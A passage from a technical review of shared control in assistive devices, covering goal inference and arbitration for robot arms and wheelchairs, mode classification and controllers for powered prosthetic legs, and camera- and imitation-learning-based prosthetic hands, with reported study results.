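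This can help early. Suppose the cup and phone are 40° apart, each 50 centimetres from the gripper and equally likely to be the goal, and the machine tries to minimise the remaining distance. Moving 10 centimetres straight at the cup brings the gripper 10 centimetres closer to the cup and 7.2 closer to the phone, an average of 8.6. Moving 10 centimetres between them brings it 9.3 centimetres closer to both, which is over 90% of the progress the machine would make if it knew the goal. If the gripper were directly between the two objects, moving toward one would mean moving away from the other, so the machine would wait for the user to favour one of them.

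An exact solution would have to account for every way the user's later inputs might change the probabilities, which is intractable for continuous movement. Javdani and colleagues use an approximation called hindsight optimization. It calculates the lowest possible cost for each goal separately, as if the machine would learn the true goal at the next moment, and then averages those costs.

This ignores the value of information, so the machine never moves somewhere just because the user's next push from there would reveal more about the goal. Javdani and colleagues accept this because users steer continuously, which provides evidence anyway, and because people find it frustrating when a machine treats them as a source of answers. That argument is weaker for someone who finds each push tiring. Even in their experiments, some users learned to let the robot do most of the work and made only small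 corrections, which leaves the software with less evidence.

Their calculation also assumed that the user would stop steering and let the robot finish, and its cost function did not include obstacles. If two equally likely goals were on either side of a post, it would send the gripper straight into the post. The framework can avoid this if the designer includes collisions in the cost function, because it evaluates the user's and machine's commands together.

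Javdani and colleagues analysed results from 22 able-bodied people in the feeding experiment. With hindsight optimization, participants speared the intended bite more often and faster than with blending or unaided control, and eight never had to switch joystick modes. Blending was not significantly better than unaided control on success, time or mode switches. Full autonomy was fastest, but it chose the bite itself, which annoyed people who wanted a different one.

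The method could also work against its user when the camera's estimate of a bite's position was slightly off, because the software kept moving the fork back to the wrong place as the user tried to correct it. In an earlier grasping experiment, ten people with robotics experience were faster with hindsight optimization than with blending, but felt less in control. One said, "I still don't like feeling it has a mind of its own".

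### Correcting only bad commands

A machine can also leave the user's command alone unless the command would lead to a bad result. In 2018, Reddy, Dragan and Levine proposed a version of this in which software learns by trial and error how much reward each possible action is likely to bring. Among the actions whose likely reward is close enough to the best, it carries out the one most similar to the user's. At the post, it would not change a heading of 30° to the left, but it would turn a driver who was heading straight for the post just far enough to miss it.

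A machine that only has to avoid collisions doesn't need to infer the user's goal, but it does need a good measure of which contacts to prevent. A wheelchair user may want to nudge a swing door open with the footrest, and software that scores every contact as a collision would stop them.

A large permitted gap lets clumsy commands through, while a small one makes the assistance almost fully autonomous. *End-to-end Optimization* criticises minimal correction for having no principled way to increase help when a user is struggling.

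The input device also limits methods that correct commands without predicting a goal. Javdani and colleagues note that these methods generally rely on the user being able to control many directions of movement at once. Someone with a two-axis joystick can't command the gripper to move and turn at the same time, so removing the errors from their command doesn't add the missing turn.

### Keeping the user's options open

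Du and colleagues' *AvE: Assistance via Empowerment* (2020) avoids goal inference by having the machine increase the user's ability to influence what happens next. Empowerment measures this ability as the greatest amount of information that a person's actions can carry about the state that follows:

empowerment(s) = max I(A; S′ | s)

A is the person's sequence of actions, S′ is the resulting state, and I is the mutual information between them. The maximum is over all the ways the person could choose their actions. If every action has a predictable result, empowerment is the base-2 logarithm of the number of different states the person can reach in a given number of steps. A wheelchair user who can reach 4 positions from a cramped corner has 2 bits of empowerment, while one who can reach 16 from the middle of a room has 4 bits. A machine that tries to increase empowerment would help the user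 out of the corner without guessing where they were going.

Du and colleagues added empowerment to the reward that an assistant learned to maximize. Empowerment is hard to calculate for continuous movement, so they used a substitute that takes less computation and tested it with people landing a simulated spacecraft.

This approach is attractive when nobody can list the possible goals, but many goals require a person to give up options. Parking under a desk leaves a wheelchair with fewer places to go, so a machine that maximized only empowerment would resist it. The measure also gives no extra weight to the options the user cares about. Designers therefore need to combine it with a signal that the user has succeeded, or with a limit on how strongly the machine can act.

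### Training the estimate and the weight together

In most of these systems, the designer builds the intent inference first and then writes a rule for using it. BRACE (Bayesian Reinforcement Assistance with Context Encoding), the system in *End-to-end Optimization*, trains the inference and the rule together. It keeps the linear blend, but a neural network sets α from the probabilities of all the goals, the state of the task and the surroundings, such as the distance to obstacles.

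The network learns from a reward that favours progress and correct goal estimates and penalizes collisions. The reward also includes a penalty proportional to α², so the machine should help only when the benefit outweighs this penalty. The training signal also updates the inference module. Goal estimates that are accurate on average can still lead the controller to help at the wrong moment, and joint training adjusts them to make such mistakes less likely.

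*End-to-end Optimization* includes a proof that, under certain assumptions, the best α falls as the goal becomes less certain and rises as the surroundings become more constrained. One of these assumptions is that the machine's action is more useful for the true goal than for the average goal. This assumption fails when every goal calls for the same action, such as pointing the fork downward, and uncertainty about the goal is then no reason for the machine to help less. This is why early help was valuable in the feeding experiment.

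Twelve people tested BRACE by steering a cursor to targets among obstacles with a game controller. They also tried two earlier methods: DQN, Reddy and colleagues' approach, and IDA, which replaces the user's action only when it estimates that the machine's action is better. In another condition, they set α themselves.

| Condition | Success | Time | Path efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| No assistance | 72.1% | 8.44 s | 0.43 |
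| User sets α | 86.8% | 4.50 s | 0.82 |
| DQN | 89.8% | 5.62 s | 0.75 |
| IDA | 92.5% | 5.07 s | 0.63 |
| BRACE | 98.3% | 3.30 s | 0.89 |

BRACE raised the success rate by 26 percentage points over unaided control, a relative gain of 36.3%, the paper's headline figure. Its α averaged 0.28 at the start of a movement and rose to 0.74 as the goal became clearer.

The other two tasks used simulated users. In one, a user giving noisy commands to a simulated two-jointed arm reached 4.8 targets a minute with BRACE, 3.7 with IDA and 2.4 without help. In the other, a pick-and-place task with three similar bins and several obstacles, the success rate was 86% with BRACE, 74% with DQN and 68% with IDA.

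Joint training seems to account for part of the gain. Success was 81.5% when the researchers froze the inference module after its initial training and 94.9% when they kept training it with the controller. The advantage over a version that used only the most likely goal was about 1% when the goal was fairly clear and 13% in scenes with many targets.

These results are promising for cursor control but are weaker evidence for assistive devices. The researchers screened the 12 participants for neurological conditions that might affect their movement, and no one used BRACE to control a physical arm. The comparison also left out hindsight optimization and confidence-based blending, so it doesn't show whether BRACE improves on either. BRACE relies on an expert policy, a separate controller that supplies the machine's part of the blend. It still succeeded 90.5% of the time with a flawed expert that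 succeeded only 63.1% of the time alone. But if the expert always steers to the right of the post, BRACE can let the user pass on the left only by reducing its own help.

### The rules compared

| Rule | What it needs to know | When it overrides the user | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence-based blend | A likely goal, a confidence measure and a plan | Increasingly, as confidence rises | Averages two safe commands into an unsafe one; gives little help while the goal is unclear |
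| Joint probability | The likely routes of the user, the machine and anyone nearby | When no safe route matches the user's command | Chooses badly if the probabilities or the map are wrong |
| Hindsight optimization | A list of goals, their probabilities and the cost of reaching each | When its added motion outweighs the user's | Pulls toward a misjudged target; never acts to learn the goal |
| Minimal correction | Which actions lead to bad results | When the user's action scores below a set limit | Blocks unusual but deliberate actions; can't supply movements the user has no way to command |
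| Empowerment | How actions change the states the user can reach | When the user's action would reduce their options | Resists goals that require giving up options |
| BRACE | Goal probabilities, surroundings, an expert policy and training data | Mostly when the goal is clear or obstacles are close | Depends on its expert and on training that resembles real use |

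## Powered prosthetic legs

A powered prosthetic leg rarely averages its user's command with its own. The user moves the thigh and the motors move the knee and ankle, so sharing control is mostly a matter of choosing the right behaviour for the motors at each moment. Most legs choose from a fixed set. A classifier picks the locomotion mode, a finite-state machine tracks the phase of the step, and each combination has its own stiffness K, rest angle θeq and damping B for impedance control, the spring-and-damper rule described earlier:

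τ = −K(θ − θeq) − B·dθ/dt

Suppose a user on level ground has just put weight on the leg. The knee is bent 20° (θ) and bending further at 50° per second (dθ/dt). If K is 3 newton-metres per degree, θeq is 5° and B is 0.1 newton-metre-seconds per degree, the torque is −3 × (20 − 5) − 0.1 × 50, or −50 newton-metres. The minus sign means the motor is straightening the knee, so the leg holds the user up.

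If the classifier wrongly picks ramp ascent, the rest angle is 25°, because people land on an uphill slope with the knee more bent. The spring term becomes +15 and the total +10, so the motor bends the knee while the user is standing on it.

Someone has to choose all these settings. Kim, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *A Mode-Unified, Continuous, and Biomimetic Control Strategy*, count at least 24 settings per mode for a leg with two motorised joints and four phases, since each joint needs three in each phase. *Configuring a Powered Knee and Ankle Prosthesis for Transfemoral Amputees* describes a leg with 140 settings across five modes, and reduces the number that need tuning for a new user to 24, partly by making stiffness depend on the weight on the leg. According to Shim and colleagues, tuning such legs still takes up to five hours per user.

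### How the classifier picks a mode

*An Adaptive Classification Strategy for Reliable Locomotion Mode Recognition* (Liu, Zhang and Huang, 2017) describes a typical recognition system. It uses EMG from seven thigh muscles and forces from a load cell in the shank. Every 20 milliseconds, the software reduces the latest 160 milliseconds of signal to a few numbers, such as the average strength of each muscle's activity and the highest and lowest force. The system has five classifiers, one for each phase of the step. The classifier for the current phase uses these numbers to identify level walking, ramp ascent, ramp descent, stair ascent or stair descent. A majority vote over the results then removes some isolated mistakes.

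Classification accuracy depends heavily on the choice of sensors. *Real-time locomotion mode detection in individuals with transfemoral amputation and osseointegration* concerns people whose prosthesis attaches directly to the thigh bone. On recorded data, the classifier was wrong 25% of the time with EMG alone, 8% with motion sensors (IMUs) alone and 5% with both.

A classifier can also get worse after training, because electrodes shift and new users change how they walk as they get used to the leg. Liu and colleagues periodically retrained their classifier on its own high-confidence decisions. In a test with one amputee, this gave more reliable control over several sessions than a fixed classifier.

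### Thirty errors a day

People with a lower-limb amputation take about 3,000 to 4,000 steps a day. Shim and colleagues point out that a classifier with 99% accuracy would therefore make 30 to 40 mistakes a day, each of which could unbalance the user.

This calculation assumes one decision per step. If the step count includes both feet, the prosthesis takes half the steps and the estimate falls to between 15 and 20. A classifier that decides every 20 milliseconds makes 50 decisions a second, so a 1% error rate would mean one wrong decision every two seconds on average. Many of those errors would occur consecutively or be corrected by the majority vote. An accuracy figure is hard to interpret without knowing what counts as one decision.

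Errors are also more common when users change modes, such as when they take the first step onto a staircase. In *Fusion of Bilateral Lower-Limb Neuromechanical Signals Improves Prediction of Locomotor Activities*, a classifier that used only the prosthesis's own sensors had an error rate of 3.75% when users changed modes and 0.53% when they stayed in one. The overall rate was 0.90%, which implies that changes of mode accounted for about one decision in nine but nearly half of the errors. Adding sensors to the thigh and shank of the other leg cut the error rate for changes of mode to 1.50%, but the remaining errors were still concentrated in these changes, where a wrong setting is most likely to matter.

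### What a wrong mode feels like

The daily count does not show how serious each mistake is. NC State's *Researchers Study Impact of Power Prosthetic Failures on Amputees* describes an experiment in which Fan Zhang, Ming Liu and Helen Huang programmed a powered knee to make mistakes on purpose while five able-bodied people and two amputees walked on it. The users did not notice some of the errors, and errors were more noticeable when they lasted longer or happened while the user was standing on the leg.

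The errors that disturbed users most also caused a large change in mechanical work, the energy the knee adds to or takes from the movement. Work is torque multiplied by the angle the joint turns through, so a wrong torque does little harm if it lasts only a moment or the joint barely moves. Zhang, Liu and Huang proposed judging classifiers by their "critical errors", the ones that affect balance, as well as by their accuracy.

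An earlier pilot with one able-bodied walker gives a more detailed picture. Errors lasting 100 milliseconds never made him feel unstable, and neither did errors late in the swing, when the knee was straightening before landing. At 200 milliseconds or more, the effect depended on which mode the leg had wrongly selected:

- Settings for standing, applied just after the foot landed, made the knee bend too little and too late, so it cushioned the landing poorly.
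- Settings for ramp ascent at the same moment made the knee bend too far, and the leg felt as if it might buckle.
- Settings for standing, applied early in the swing, kept the knee too straight, which leaves less room for the toe to clear the ground.

According to *Intuitive and versatile bionic legs*, users find classification errors hard to understand and compensate for because they can't see how their muscle signals affect the leg's behaviour. Someone whose knee gives way on level ground may not know that the leg was set for a ramp.

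### A window for changing modes

If a brief error can be harmless, a slightly late change of mode may be too. Zhang, Liu and Huang (2015) tested this in *Investigation of Timing to Switch Control Mode in Powered Knee Prostheses* with five able-bodied people and two amputees, who walked on and off a ramp with an 8° slope. The experimenters switched the knee's settings at ten moments, spread over the stride before the prosthetic foot reached the new surface and the stride after. Each person made 120 transitions.

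Every type of transition had three or four consecutive phases in which the switch disturbed nobody. This period typically lasted from just before the prosthetic foot left the old surface until it landed on the new one. The group had previously set the start of the swing as the deadline for switching from level ground to a ramp, which turned out to be stricter than necessary.

Switches outside the window changed mechanical work by more than the limits from the imposed-error experiment, which varied greatly with the phase of the step. When able-bodied users walked onto the ramp and the knee switched too late, it did about 0.06 joules less work per kilogram of body weight than it should have, both just after the foot landed and just before it left the ground. That loss was tolerable only in the second of these phases. While the prosthetic leg alone supported the user, a loss of only 0.007 joules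 per kilogram, or about half a joule for someone weighing 80 kilograms, was too much.

Nobody had to stop, even when the switch came at a bad time. However, users sometimes reported feeling unstable when their measured whole-body motion was still in the normal range. Zhang and colleagues considered these reports more clinically relevant than the measurements, since users lose confidence in a leg that feels unsafe even if they don't fall.

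These results come from tests on a gentle ramp, with a safety harness and after at least ten hours of practice. The prototype knee couldn't bend far enough for normal stair climbing, so the study gives no safe window for stairs.

### Waiting 90 milliseconds

A designer can use some of this window to make the classifier more accurate. In one experiment, six people with above-knee amputations used a powered knee and ankle on level ground, a ramp and short staircases. The leg waited 90 milliseconds before responding to a change of mode, which gave the classifier more data from the new movement. In a comparison on recorded data, the delay reduced the average error rate from 1.65% to 0.43% for decisions at heel contact, and from 0.47% to 0.13% at toe-off, when the foot leaves the ground.

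That would reduce the errors from 50–66 a day to 13–17, assuming 3,000 to 4,000 steps a day and one decision per step, made at heel contact. The real numbers would differ, because people change modes far more often in a laboratory than at home.

Such a short wait works partly because many classification errors are mistakes about when a change happens. *Ambulation Mode Classification of Individuals with Transfemoral Amputation through A-Mode Sonomyography* tested a classifier that used ultrasound signals from the thigh muscles. Forty percent of its errors began or ended within 100 milliseconds of a change of mode, and nearly all of those came from recognising the change slightly too early or too late. Waiting gives ambiguous signals time to become clear, but it helps less when a classifier mistakes level ground for a downhill ramp while the user is partway along a corridor.

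During the wait, the leg keeps its old settings for another 90 milliseconds, about a sixth of a typical swing. A leg approaching a stair would therefore begin the swing as if the floor were level. The delay had little effect on the six users. A longer wait might reduce errors further, but it would leave less time to lift the foot over the step.

### One set of rules for every activity

Some recent controllers do without a classifier. Sullivan, Cowan and colleagues built one with only two states, foot on the ground and foot off the ground (*Unified Control of a Powered Knee-Ankle Prosthesis*, 2025). In each state, a few rules control the motors based on angles, speeds and loads that the leg can measure directly.

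One of these rules helps the user raise their body. The more the knee is bent when the foot lands, the harder the motor pushes as the knee straightens. On level ground, people land with the knee nearly straight, so the motor adds little. On stairs, the users' prosthetic knees were bent about 70° at landing, and the motor supplied about 49 newton-metres of torque. Someone getting up from a chair also starts with a bent knee and gets the same kind of push, so the software does not need to distinguish chairs from stairs.

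While the foot is in the air, the controller blends two movements:

knee target = (1 − s) × walking swing + s × thigh-following swing

The walking swing straightens the knee smoothly in about half a second. The thigh-following swing bends the knee as the user raises the thigh, as stair climbing requires. The software blends the two using a weight s, which starts between 0 and 1 depending on the knee's angle at toe-off and is updated every 2 milliseconds. A high, fast thigh lift increases s, which at the published rate can go from 0 to 1 in about an eighth of a second. The blend has the same form as the linear blend of user and machine commands, but here the machine generates both commands and the user's thigh movement sets the weight.

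Three amputees used the leg to walk at different speeds and slopes, cross rough ground, climb stairs, and sit down and stand up. On the step from level ground to the first stair, the prosthetic knee bent to 67° on average, compared with 90° in able-bodied people, but all three amputees cleared the stair.

One of the three also used the leg outside the laboratory. In 3 minutes and 11 seconds, he got out of a car, crossed a car park and a grassy slope, walked through a shop and used stairs. He took about 130 strides and made nine transitions between activities without tripping. This is a good demonstration that the leg can handle varied activities, but it is weak evidence of reliability. He had practised the route three times, and a classifier that made one error per hundred strides would still have had about a 27% chance of making none in 130.

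The controller also can't distinguish activities that produce similar sensor readings. Sitting down and descending stairs both bring the thigh in front of the body, so the knee resists bending equally in both. Sullivan and colleagues note that users may want more resistance on stairs, where one leg carries all their weight, than when sitting down, which uses both legs. A classifier could give each activity its own setting if it recognised the activity correctly.

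### Settings that change with the slope

Kim and colleagues kept impedance control and a four-phase state machine but replaced the separate modes with a single number, the slope of the ground. Stairs are treated as steep slopes, so steps 127 millimetres high count as a 24° slope. The software takes the stiffness K, damping B and equilibrium angle θeq from smooth surfaces that were fitted to the movements of able-bodied people and cover slopes from a 35° descent to a 35° ascent. A small error in the slope therefore changes the settings only slightly, whereas an error by a mode classifier can switch the leg to a different set of settings.

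Ten people with above-knee amputations tested the leg. It handled a 13° ramp and a 15° staircase, neither of which was in the data used to build the surfaces. Peak knee torque averaged 101% of the model's value going up and 79% going down.

The ankle did worse, reaching 75% of the intended peak torque going up and 56% going down. Part of the shortfall came from using a single rule for every slope. A conventional controller can start push-off once the ankle has bent to a certain angle, but that angle differs between modes. Kim and colleagues instead started push-off when the user's other foot passed the prosthetic one. The ankle often hadn't bent far enough by then, so the difference between θ and θeq was too small to produce the intended torque. On steep descents, the model also required more ankle bend than the prosthesis could provide.

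The experiment supplied the slope as an input, so the results show how well the leg moves when it already has the right information. Getting that information is the problem a mode classifier is meant to solve, and in daily use the leg would have to estimate the slope from its sensors or a camera. Slope alone may also be too little information when a ramp is as steep as a staircase, because the foot touches a 14° ramp and a 14° staircase in different ways.

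### From sensors directly to torque

Shim and colleagues built neural networks that also remove the impedance settings. They trained the networks on nearly 30,000 steps by 18 people with above-knee amputations, who had walked on powered legs with ordinary impedance controllers. While the foot is on the ground, a network uses almost two seconds of readings from 28 sensor channels to predict the torques that those controllers would have produced.

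Three able-bodied people and one amputee then walked with the networks controlling the leg. The prosthetic knee bent more on steeper ramps. When the amputee raised the thigh to climb a stair, the leg kept the knee bent through the swing and straightened it after the foot landed, without any label for stairs. These results show that the approach can work, but four participants are too few to estimate reliably how often it fails.

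#### Good predictions that didn't last

To compare the network with a conventional controller, the researchers first replayed sensor recordings from a walk under that controller and checked whether the network would have done the same thing. They then let the network drive the leg. The table gives the agreement as R², which is 1 for a perfect match and 0 for predictions no better than always guessing the average.

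| Quantity | Replayed recordings | Network driving the leg |
|---|---|---|
| Knee angle | 0.99 | 0.98 |
| Ankle angle | 0.97 | 0.68 |
| Ankle torque | 0.99 | 0.80 |
| Knee torque | 0.00 | 0.04 |

The ankle results got much worse because the network's errors affected its own inputs. In a replay, a slightly wrong torque does not affect the next sensor reading, which has already been recorded. On the leg, it moves the ankle to a slightly wrong angle. The next reading then differs a little from anything in the training data, which makes the next torque less accurate.

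If each prediction adds an error of 0.1° and the leg carries over 90% of its existing error, the total error grows toward 0.1 / (1 − 0.9), or 1°, ten times what a replay would show. If the leg carried over more than 100%, the error would keep growing until something else stopped it.

Shim and colleagues suggest training the network on the situations its own commands lead to, so that it learns to recover from small deviations. They had not yet done this.

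The poor match at the knee also appeared in the replay, so it has a different cause. Experimenters had tuned the legs in the training data differently for each user, and the network seems to have learned a compromise between those tunings, whereas the conventional controller in the comparison used only one of them. The replay score of 0.99 for ankle torque overstates the network's accuracy, because it comes from walking at a single speed. On recordings from amputees who were not in the training data, the average R² for ankle torque was between 0.37 and 0.59, depending on the mode.

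The same caution applies to the classifier error rates above, including the improvement from waiting 90 milliseconds. They also come from recorded data, in which a wrong decision could not change the user's next step.

#### A newcomer who got less help at higher speed

People push off harder with the ankle when they walk faster, and the prosthetic leg should do the same. In the training data, peak ankle torque rose by 0.96 newton-metres per kilogram of body weight for each extra metre per second. It rose by an average of 0.85 for the three participants who had used a powered leg before, but fell by 0.47 for the fourth, an able-bodied participant who was new to the device.

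When an 80-kilogram user speeds up from 0.4 to 0.8 metres per second, the training trend would increase ankle torque by about 31 newton-metres, whereas the newcomer's trend would reduce it by about 15.

To find the cause, the researchers calculated how much each sensor contributed to the network's output. One load-cell signal, the moment bending the shank forward or backward, accounted for about 72% of the rise in ankle torque above its quiet-standing value. When they set that signal to zero in recorded data, the predicted peak torque fell by 76%. This moment normally increases with walking speed, so the network had learned to use it as a measure of speed.

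The newcomer put weight on the leg in an unusual way, and the moment did not rise with walking speed as it did for the others. The network had learned to rely on the moment as an indicator of speed, so it reduced its help as this person walked faster.

This result comes from one person, who wore the prosthesis on an adaptor below a bent knee, so inexperience may not fully explain it. The average trend across all four participants, including the newcomer, was still upward, but the uncertainty range included no increase. The case matters because every user is new at first, and someone still learning to trust the leg with their weight may load it in ways missing from the training data.

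### Where the error goes

Removing the classifier mostly spreads the error out rather than eliminating it. It does prevent one serious failure, in which a single wrong decision leaves the leg with the wrong settings for a whole stride. Shim and colleagues' leg still makes one yes-or-no decision, but this decision is less risky because the leg measures the load on the foot directly and can correct a mistake as soon as the load crosses the threshold again.

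The leg still has to infer what the user is doing, but ambiguous sensor readings now lead to the wrong amount of bend or torque. On ramps, the network bent the knee less at landing than the controllers it had learned from, and the gap was widest on the shallowest slopes. Shim and colleagues attribute this partly to the large share of level walking in the training data. Sensor readings on a shallow ramp also resemble those on level ground, and a network trained to minimise its average squared error will output a value in between when the readings don't distinguish the two. If level ground needs no extra bend, a ramp needs 10°, and the two are equally likely, the network will output 5° and be 5° off every time, whereas a classifier would be right half the time and 10° off the other half.

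Whether that is an improvement depends on the movement. Users can probably compensate for five degrees too little bend on a gentle ramp. At a staircase, a swing halfway between a level step and a stair step could catch the toe on the edge of the stair, much as averaging two safe headings can steer a wheelchair into a post.

Spread-out errors are also harder to detect. Engineers can count wrong modes, and a classifier can output a confidence level, which lets the leg delay an uncertain change. The network in Shim and colleagues' leg outputs a torque without a confidence level, including for the newcomer. The weak ankle push-off in Kim and colleagues' experiment affected users throughout, but a count of misclassified steps would not include it.

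None of the three studies measured whether people stumble less without a classifier. Counting classification errors can't show this, because two of the controllers don't classify and the third was given the slope. The change in mechanical work that Zhang and colleagues used would allow a fairer comparison, because engineers can calculate it from knee torque and motion in any of these legs.

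## Prosthetic hands that grasp and release on their own

Most prosthetic hands act only on explicit EMG signals from the user, because reaching for objects lacks the regular rhythm of walking, from which a powered leg can infer much of what the user wants.

Controlling a prosthetic hand with two electrodes is hard work if the hand can do more than open and close. The Hannes, a prosthetic hand used in research in Genoa, has motors to bend the wrist, rotate the wrist, and open or close the fingers together, but the electrodes can drive only one of these movements at a time. To pick up a bottle, the user might rotate the wrist, tense both muscles at once to switch movements, bend the wrist, switch again and close the fingers.

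In *Bring Your Own Grasp Generator* (Stracquadanio, Vasile and colleagues, 2025), three amputees controlled the Hannes hand in this way. All three had used EMG control before, but the researchers noticed that they struggled to keep switching by co-contraction. One changed to a push-button after 12 of 30 grasps, and another used the button throughout. *HannesImitation* (Alessi, Vasile and colleagues, 2025) links the mental load of such control to users becoming dissatisfied with their devices and eventually abandoning them.

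Some commercial hands avoid switching by recognising a different pattern of muscle activity for each movement, but users have to retrain them when their EMG signals drift. Another way to reduce the burden on users is to let the machine make some of the decisions.

### Grip force after contact

It is fairly safe to let the machine control grip force, because the user has already chosen what to hold. Matos, Capsi-Morales and Piazza (2025), in *Autonomous slip control inspired by human physiology for improved shared control strategy*, note that a hand can vibrate against the user's skin to warn that an object is slipping, but the loop from sensor to user to motor takes about a second. In their design, the user opens and closes the hand by EMG. When the EMG signals stop and the hand is touching something, the software adjusts the grip.

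The software compares two forces. Normal force presses the finger and the object together, while shear force, such as the object's weight, pulls the object along the finger. The object stays in place as long as

shear force ≤ μ × normal force

where μ, the coefficient of friction, depends on the two surfaces. The software doesn't know μ for a new object, so it begins by checking the force signals for the vibrations that slipping produces, and tightens the grip when it finds them. After a second without slipping, it records the current ratio of shear to normal force and tries to maintain it. Suppose the shear force on a cup is 2 newtons and the normal force is 5, a ratio of 0.4. If someone pours in water until the shear force reaches 3 newtons, the hand tightens until the normal force is 7.5.

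Matos and colleagues used a robot arm to knock objects held by an artificial hand, causing 780 slips across four controllers. The controller that combined vibration detection with the force ratio gripped more lightly than the one that used vibration detection alone, and the objects' peak acceleration did not differ significantly between the two. In a single lifting test, a controller that used only the force ratio dropped a weighted cylinder, apparently because it had recorded the ratio before the grip was stable.

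These tests show that the reflex works but not how well people can use it, because nobody wore the hand and direct commands replaced the EMG signals. The reflex could also interfere when the user hands something over. If another person took hold of the cup and pulled, the added shear force would make the hand grip harder until the user opened it by EMG.

### Wrist angle and hand shape

To set the wrist, a prosthetic hand has to infer how the user wants to hold the object. *Continuous Wrist Control on the Hannes Prosthesis* (Vasile, Maiettini and colleagues, 2025) describes a hand with a camera in the palm. As the user's arm moves, the software turns the wrist to keep the object in the centre of the image. When the user gives an EMG signal, a neural network finds the part of the object nearest the centre and sets the wrist to grasp it from the top or the side. The user then closes the fingers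 by EMG.

A standard tracking method sometimes rotated the wrist outward, leaving the palm facing away from the object. In simulation, it reached a natural position from 13 of 20 starting points. Vasile and colleagues gave wrist rotation a separate rule that always turns the palm toward the object. With this rule, the hand reached a natural position from all 20 points, but more slowly. They also ran the system on a real Hannes arm, but had not yet tested it with amputees.

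Stracquadanio and colleagues automated more of the grasp. The user points the palm at an object and co-contracts once. From a single colour image, the software estimates the object's shape and generates many possible grasps. It tracks the hand's approach and chooses the grasp that the hand comes closest to, typically once it is within 5 centimetres. The wrist turns to match, and two seconds later the fingers close. The user signals the start explicitly with the co-contraction, and the software infers which grasp the user wants from the path of the arm.

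With the camera system, the three amputees succeeded in 84% of grasps and took 17.0 seconds on average. Ordinary EMG control gave 87% and 24.4 seconds with co-contraction switching, and 97% and 19.8 seconds with push-button switching. These averages come from different sets of people, since only one amputee used both kinds of switching. Judging by pupil size, a rough measure of mental effort, the camera system seemed easier for two of the three.

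In tests, ten able-bodied people had particular trouble with a mug, succeeding only 58% of the time. The software tended to choose a grasp around the outside of the mug, which was too wide for even a fully open hand.

### When the machine chooses the wrong angle

An earlier experiment tested what happens when the user disagrees with the machine about the wrist. Mouchoux, Bravo-Cabrera and colleagues (2021), in *Impact of Shared Control Modalities on Performance and Usability of Semi-autonomous Prostheses*, compared three ways of sharing control:

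- **Sequential:** any command from the user switches off the automation, which resumes 1.5 seconds after the last command.
- **Simultaneous:** the automation works only while the user is driving one of the movements, and it controls the others.
- **Continuous:** the automation is always on, except for the movement the user is driving.

Ten able-bodied people used a prosthesis to grasp a box and a cylinder from set directions while pressing a button whenever they heard a beep. The researchers replaced the camera with motion capture and stored the correct wrist angles in advance to keep technical faults from affecting the comparison. Users selected a movement by pressing buttons inside an adaptor with their hand, and EMG set only its speed. In some trials, the researchers secretly added an error of 30° or 60° to the angles the machine chose.

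Without errors, all three schemes were faster than manual control. With a 30° error, the simultaneous scheme was slower than manual control, and with a 60° error, all three were slower. The errors added a median of 3.1 seconds to the task with sequential sharing, 6.3 with simultaneous and 9.1 with continuous. With the 60° error, people reacted to the beeps faster in the sequential scheme than in the other two.

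The simultaneous and continuous schemes did badly because they could undo the user's corrections. If the user corrected the wrist's rotation and then began to bend the wrist, the machine could rotate it back to the wrong angle. In the sequential scheme, the user's first correction stopped all the automation and left the hand under manual control. This helps only if the user notices the error in time to correct it. A wrist turns gradually and visibly as the arm approaches an object, but a hand that opens at the wrong moment may drop the object before the user can react.

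### Closing without a command

Alessi and colleagues used a neural network to control when the Hannes hand closes, without any EMG signal. They trained it by imitation learning, in which a network learns to reproduce recorded demonstrations. They recorded 450 grasps of 15 objects, using a keyboard to control the wrist and fingers as the hand approached. The network predicts the next eight commands from the palm camera's images and the positions of the fingers and wrist. The hand carries out four of these before the network predicts again, so it can respond if the arm or object moves.

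The trained network succeeded in 79.3% of 450 trials. It did best when another person held out the object, at 89.3%, compared with 80.6% for objects on a table and 68% for objects on a shelf. Alessi and colleagues attribute the higher handover rate to natural cooperation between the two people, since the giver can move the object to suit the hand.

They also compared the network with the wrist controller of Vasile and colleagues on five objects that the network had not seen. Neither system controlled when the hand let go. The older system succeeded more often at the table (92% to 68%) and at the shelf (80% to 74%). When a person held the object, it succeeded only 16% of the time, against 86% for the network, because it confused the object with the person's body. The comparison is uneven because the older system had trained on those five objects and only had to set the wrist correctly, while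 the network had to complete the grasp.

### One grasp and one release

Shi, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Biosignals-Free Autonomous Prosthetic Hand Control via Imitation Learning*, automated the release as well. Their system uses the Ability Hand, which has one motor for each finger and two for the thumb, with six force sensors in each fingertip. A camera on the wrist sees the hand and whatever is in front of it. One person demonstrated grasping and releasing seven objects, and a neural network learned to predict the hand's movements:

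next joint targets = D(image, recent joint positions and fingertip forces, z)

D is the trained network, and the joint targets are the positions the six motors should move to over the next several time steps. The random input z comes from a training method for situations where several movements would be reasonable. Successive predictions overlap, and the software combines them to smooth the movement.

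Suppose the wearer wants to move a bottle across a table. As the arm approaches, the image shows a bottle, the joint positions show an open hand, and the fingertip forces are near zero. The network outputs targets that keep the fingers open until the hand is beside the bottle, then close them. The fingers now block much of the camera's view, but the fingertip forces show that they are touching the bottle and how hard they are pressing. The network keeps the fingers closed while the wearer lifts and carries the bottle.

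When the wearer lowers the bottle, the image shows the table getting closer. In the demonstrations, a hand holding an object near a table soon released it, so the network outputs targets that open the fingers. The joint positions and forces help it distinguish this from the start of the task, when the hand was also near a bottle and a table but was empty. The wearer only moves their arm and never gives an explicit signal.

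### Making the grasp more reliable

A network trained on a few demonstrations may depend on details irrelevant to the task. In *Simulation-Driven Imitation Learning for Biosignals-Free Shared-Autonomy Prosthetic Grasping*, Shi, Lu and colleagues (2026) tested an earlier network trained only on grasps at a white table. It succeeded in 99% of trials at a white table and 98% at a brown one. At a yellow table with a different background, it failed every time because the fingers closed before the wearer had reached for anything.

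For more variety, the researchers generated 2,000 grasps in simulation, using 200 objects and ten furnished rooms. In each, the simulated wrist follows a path based on human reaching and slows to a stop at the object as the fingers close. Twelve able-bodied people then tested the old and new networks on a real prosthetic hand, in 1,800 trials with five objects. The simulation-trained network succeeded in 90%, 92% and 95% of trials in the three scenes, or 92% overall. The old network succeeded in 66% overall because it was nearly perfect in two scenes but failed completely in the third.

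The new network's failures included 32 in which the object slipped or the grip was too weak and 25 in which the fingers didn't close. The hand closed too early only once. This version had no fingertip force readings, so a slip reflex like the one Matos and colleagues built might prevent some of the weak grips.

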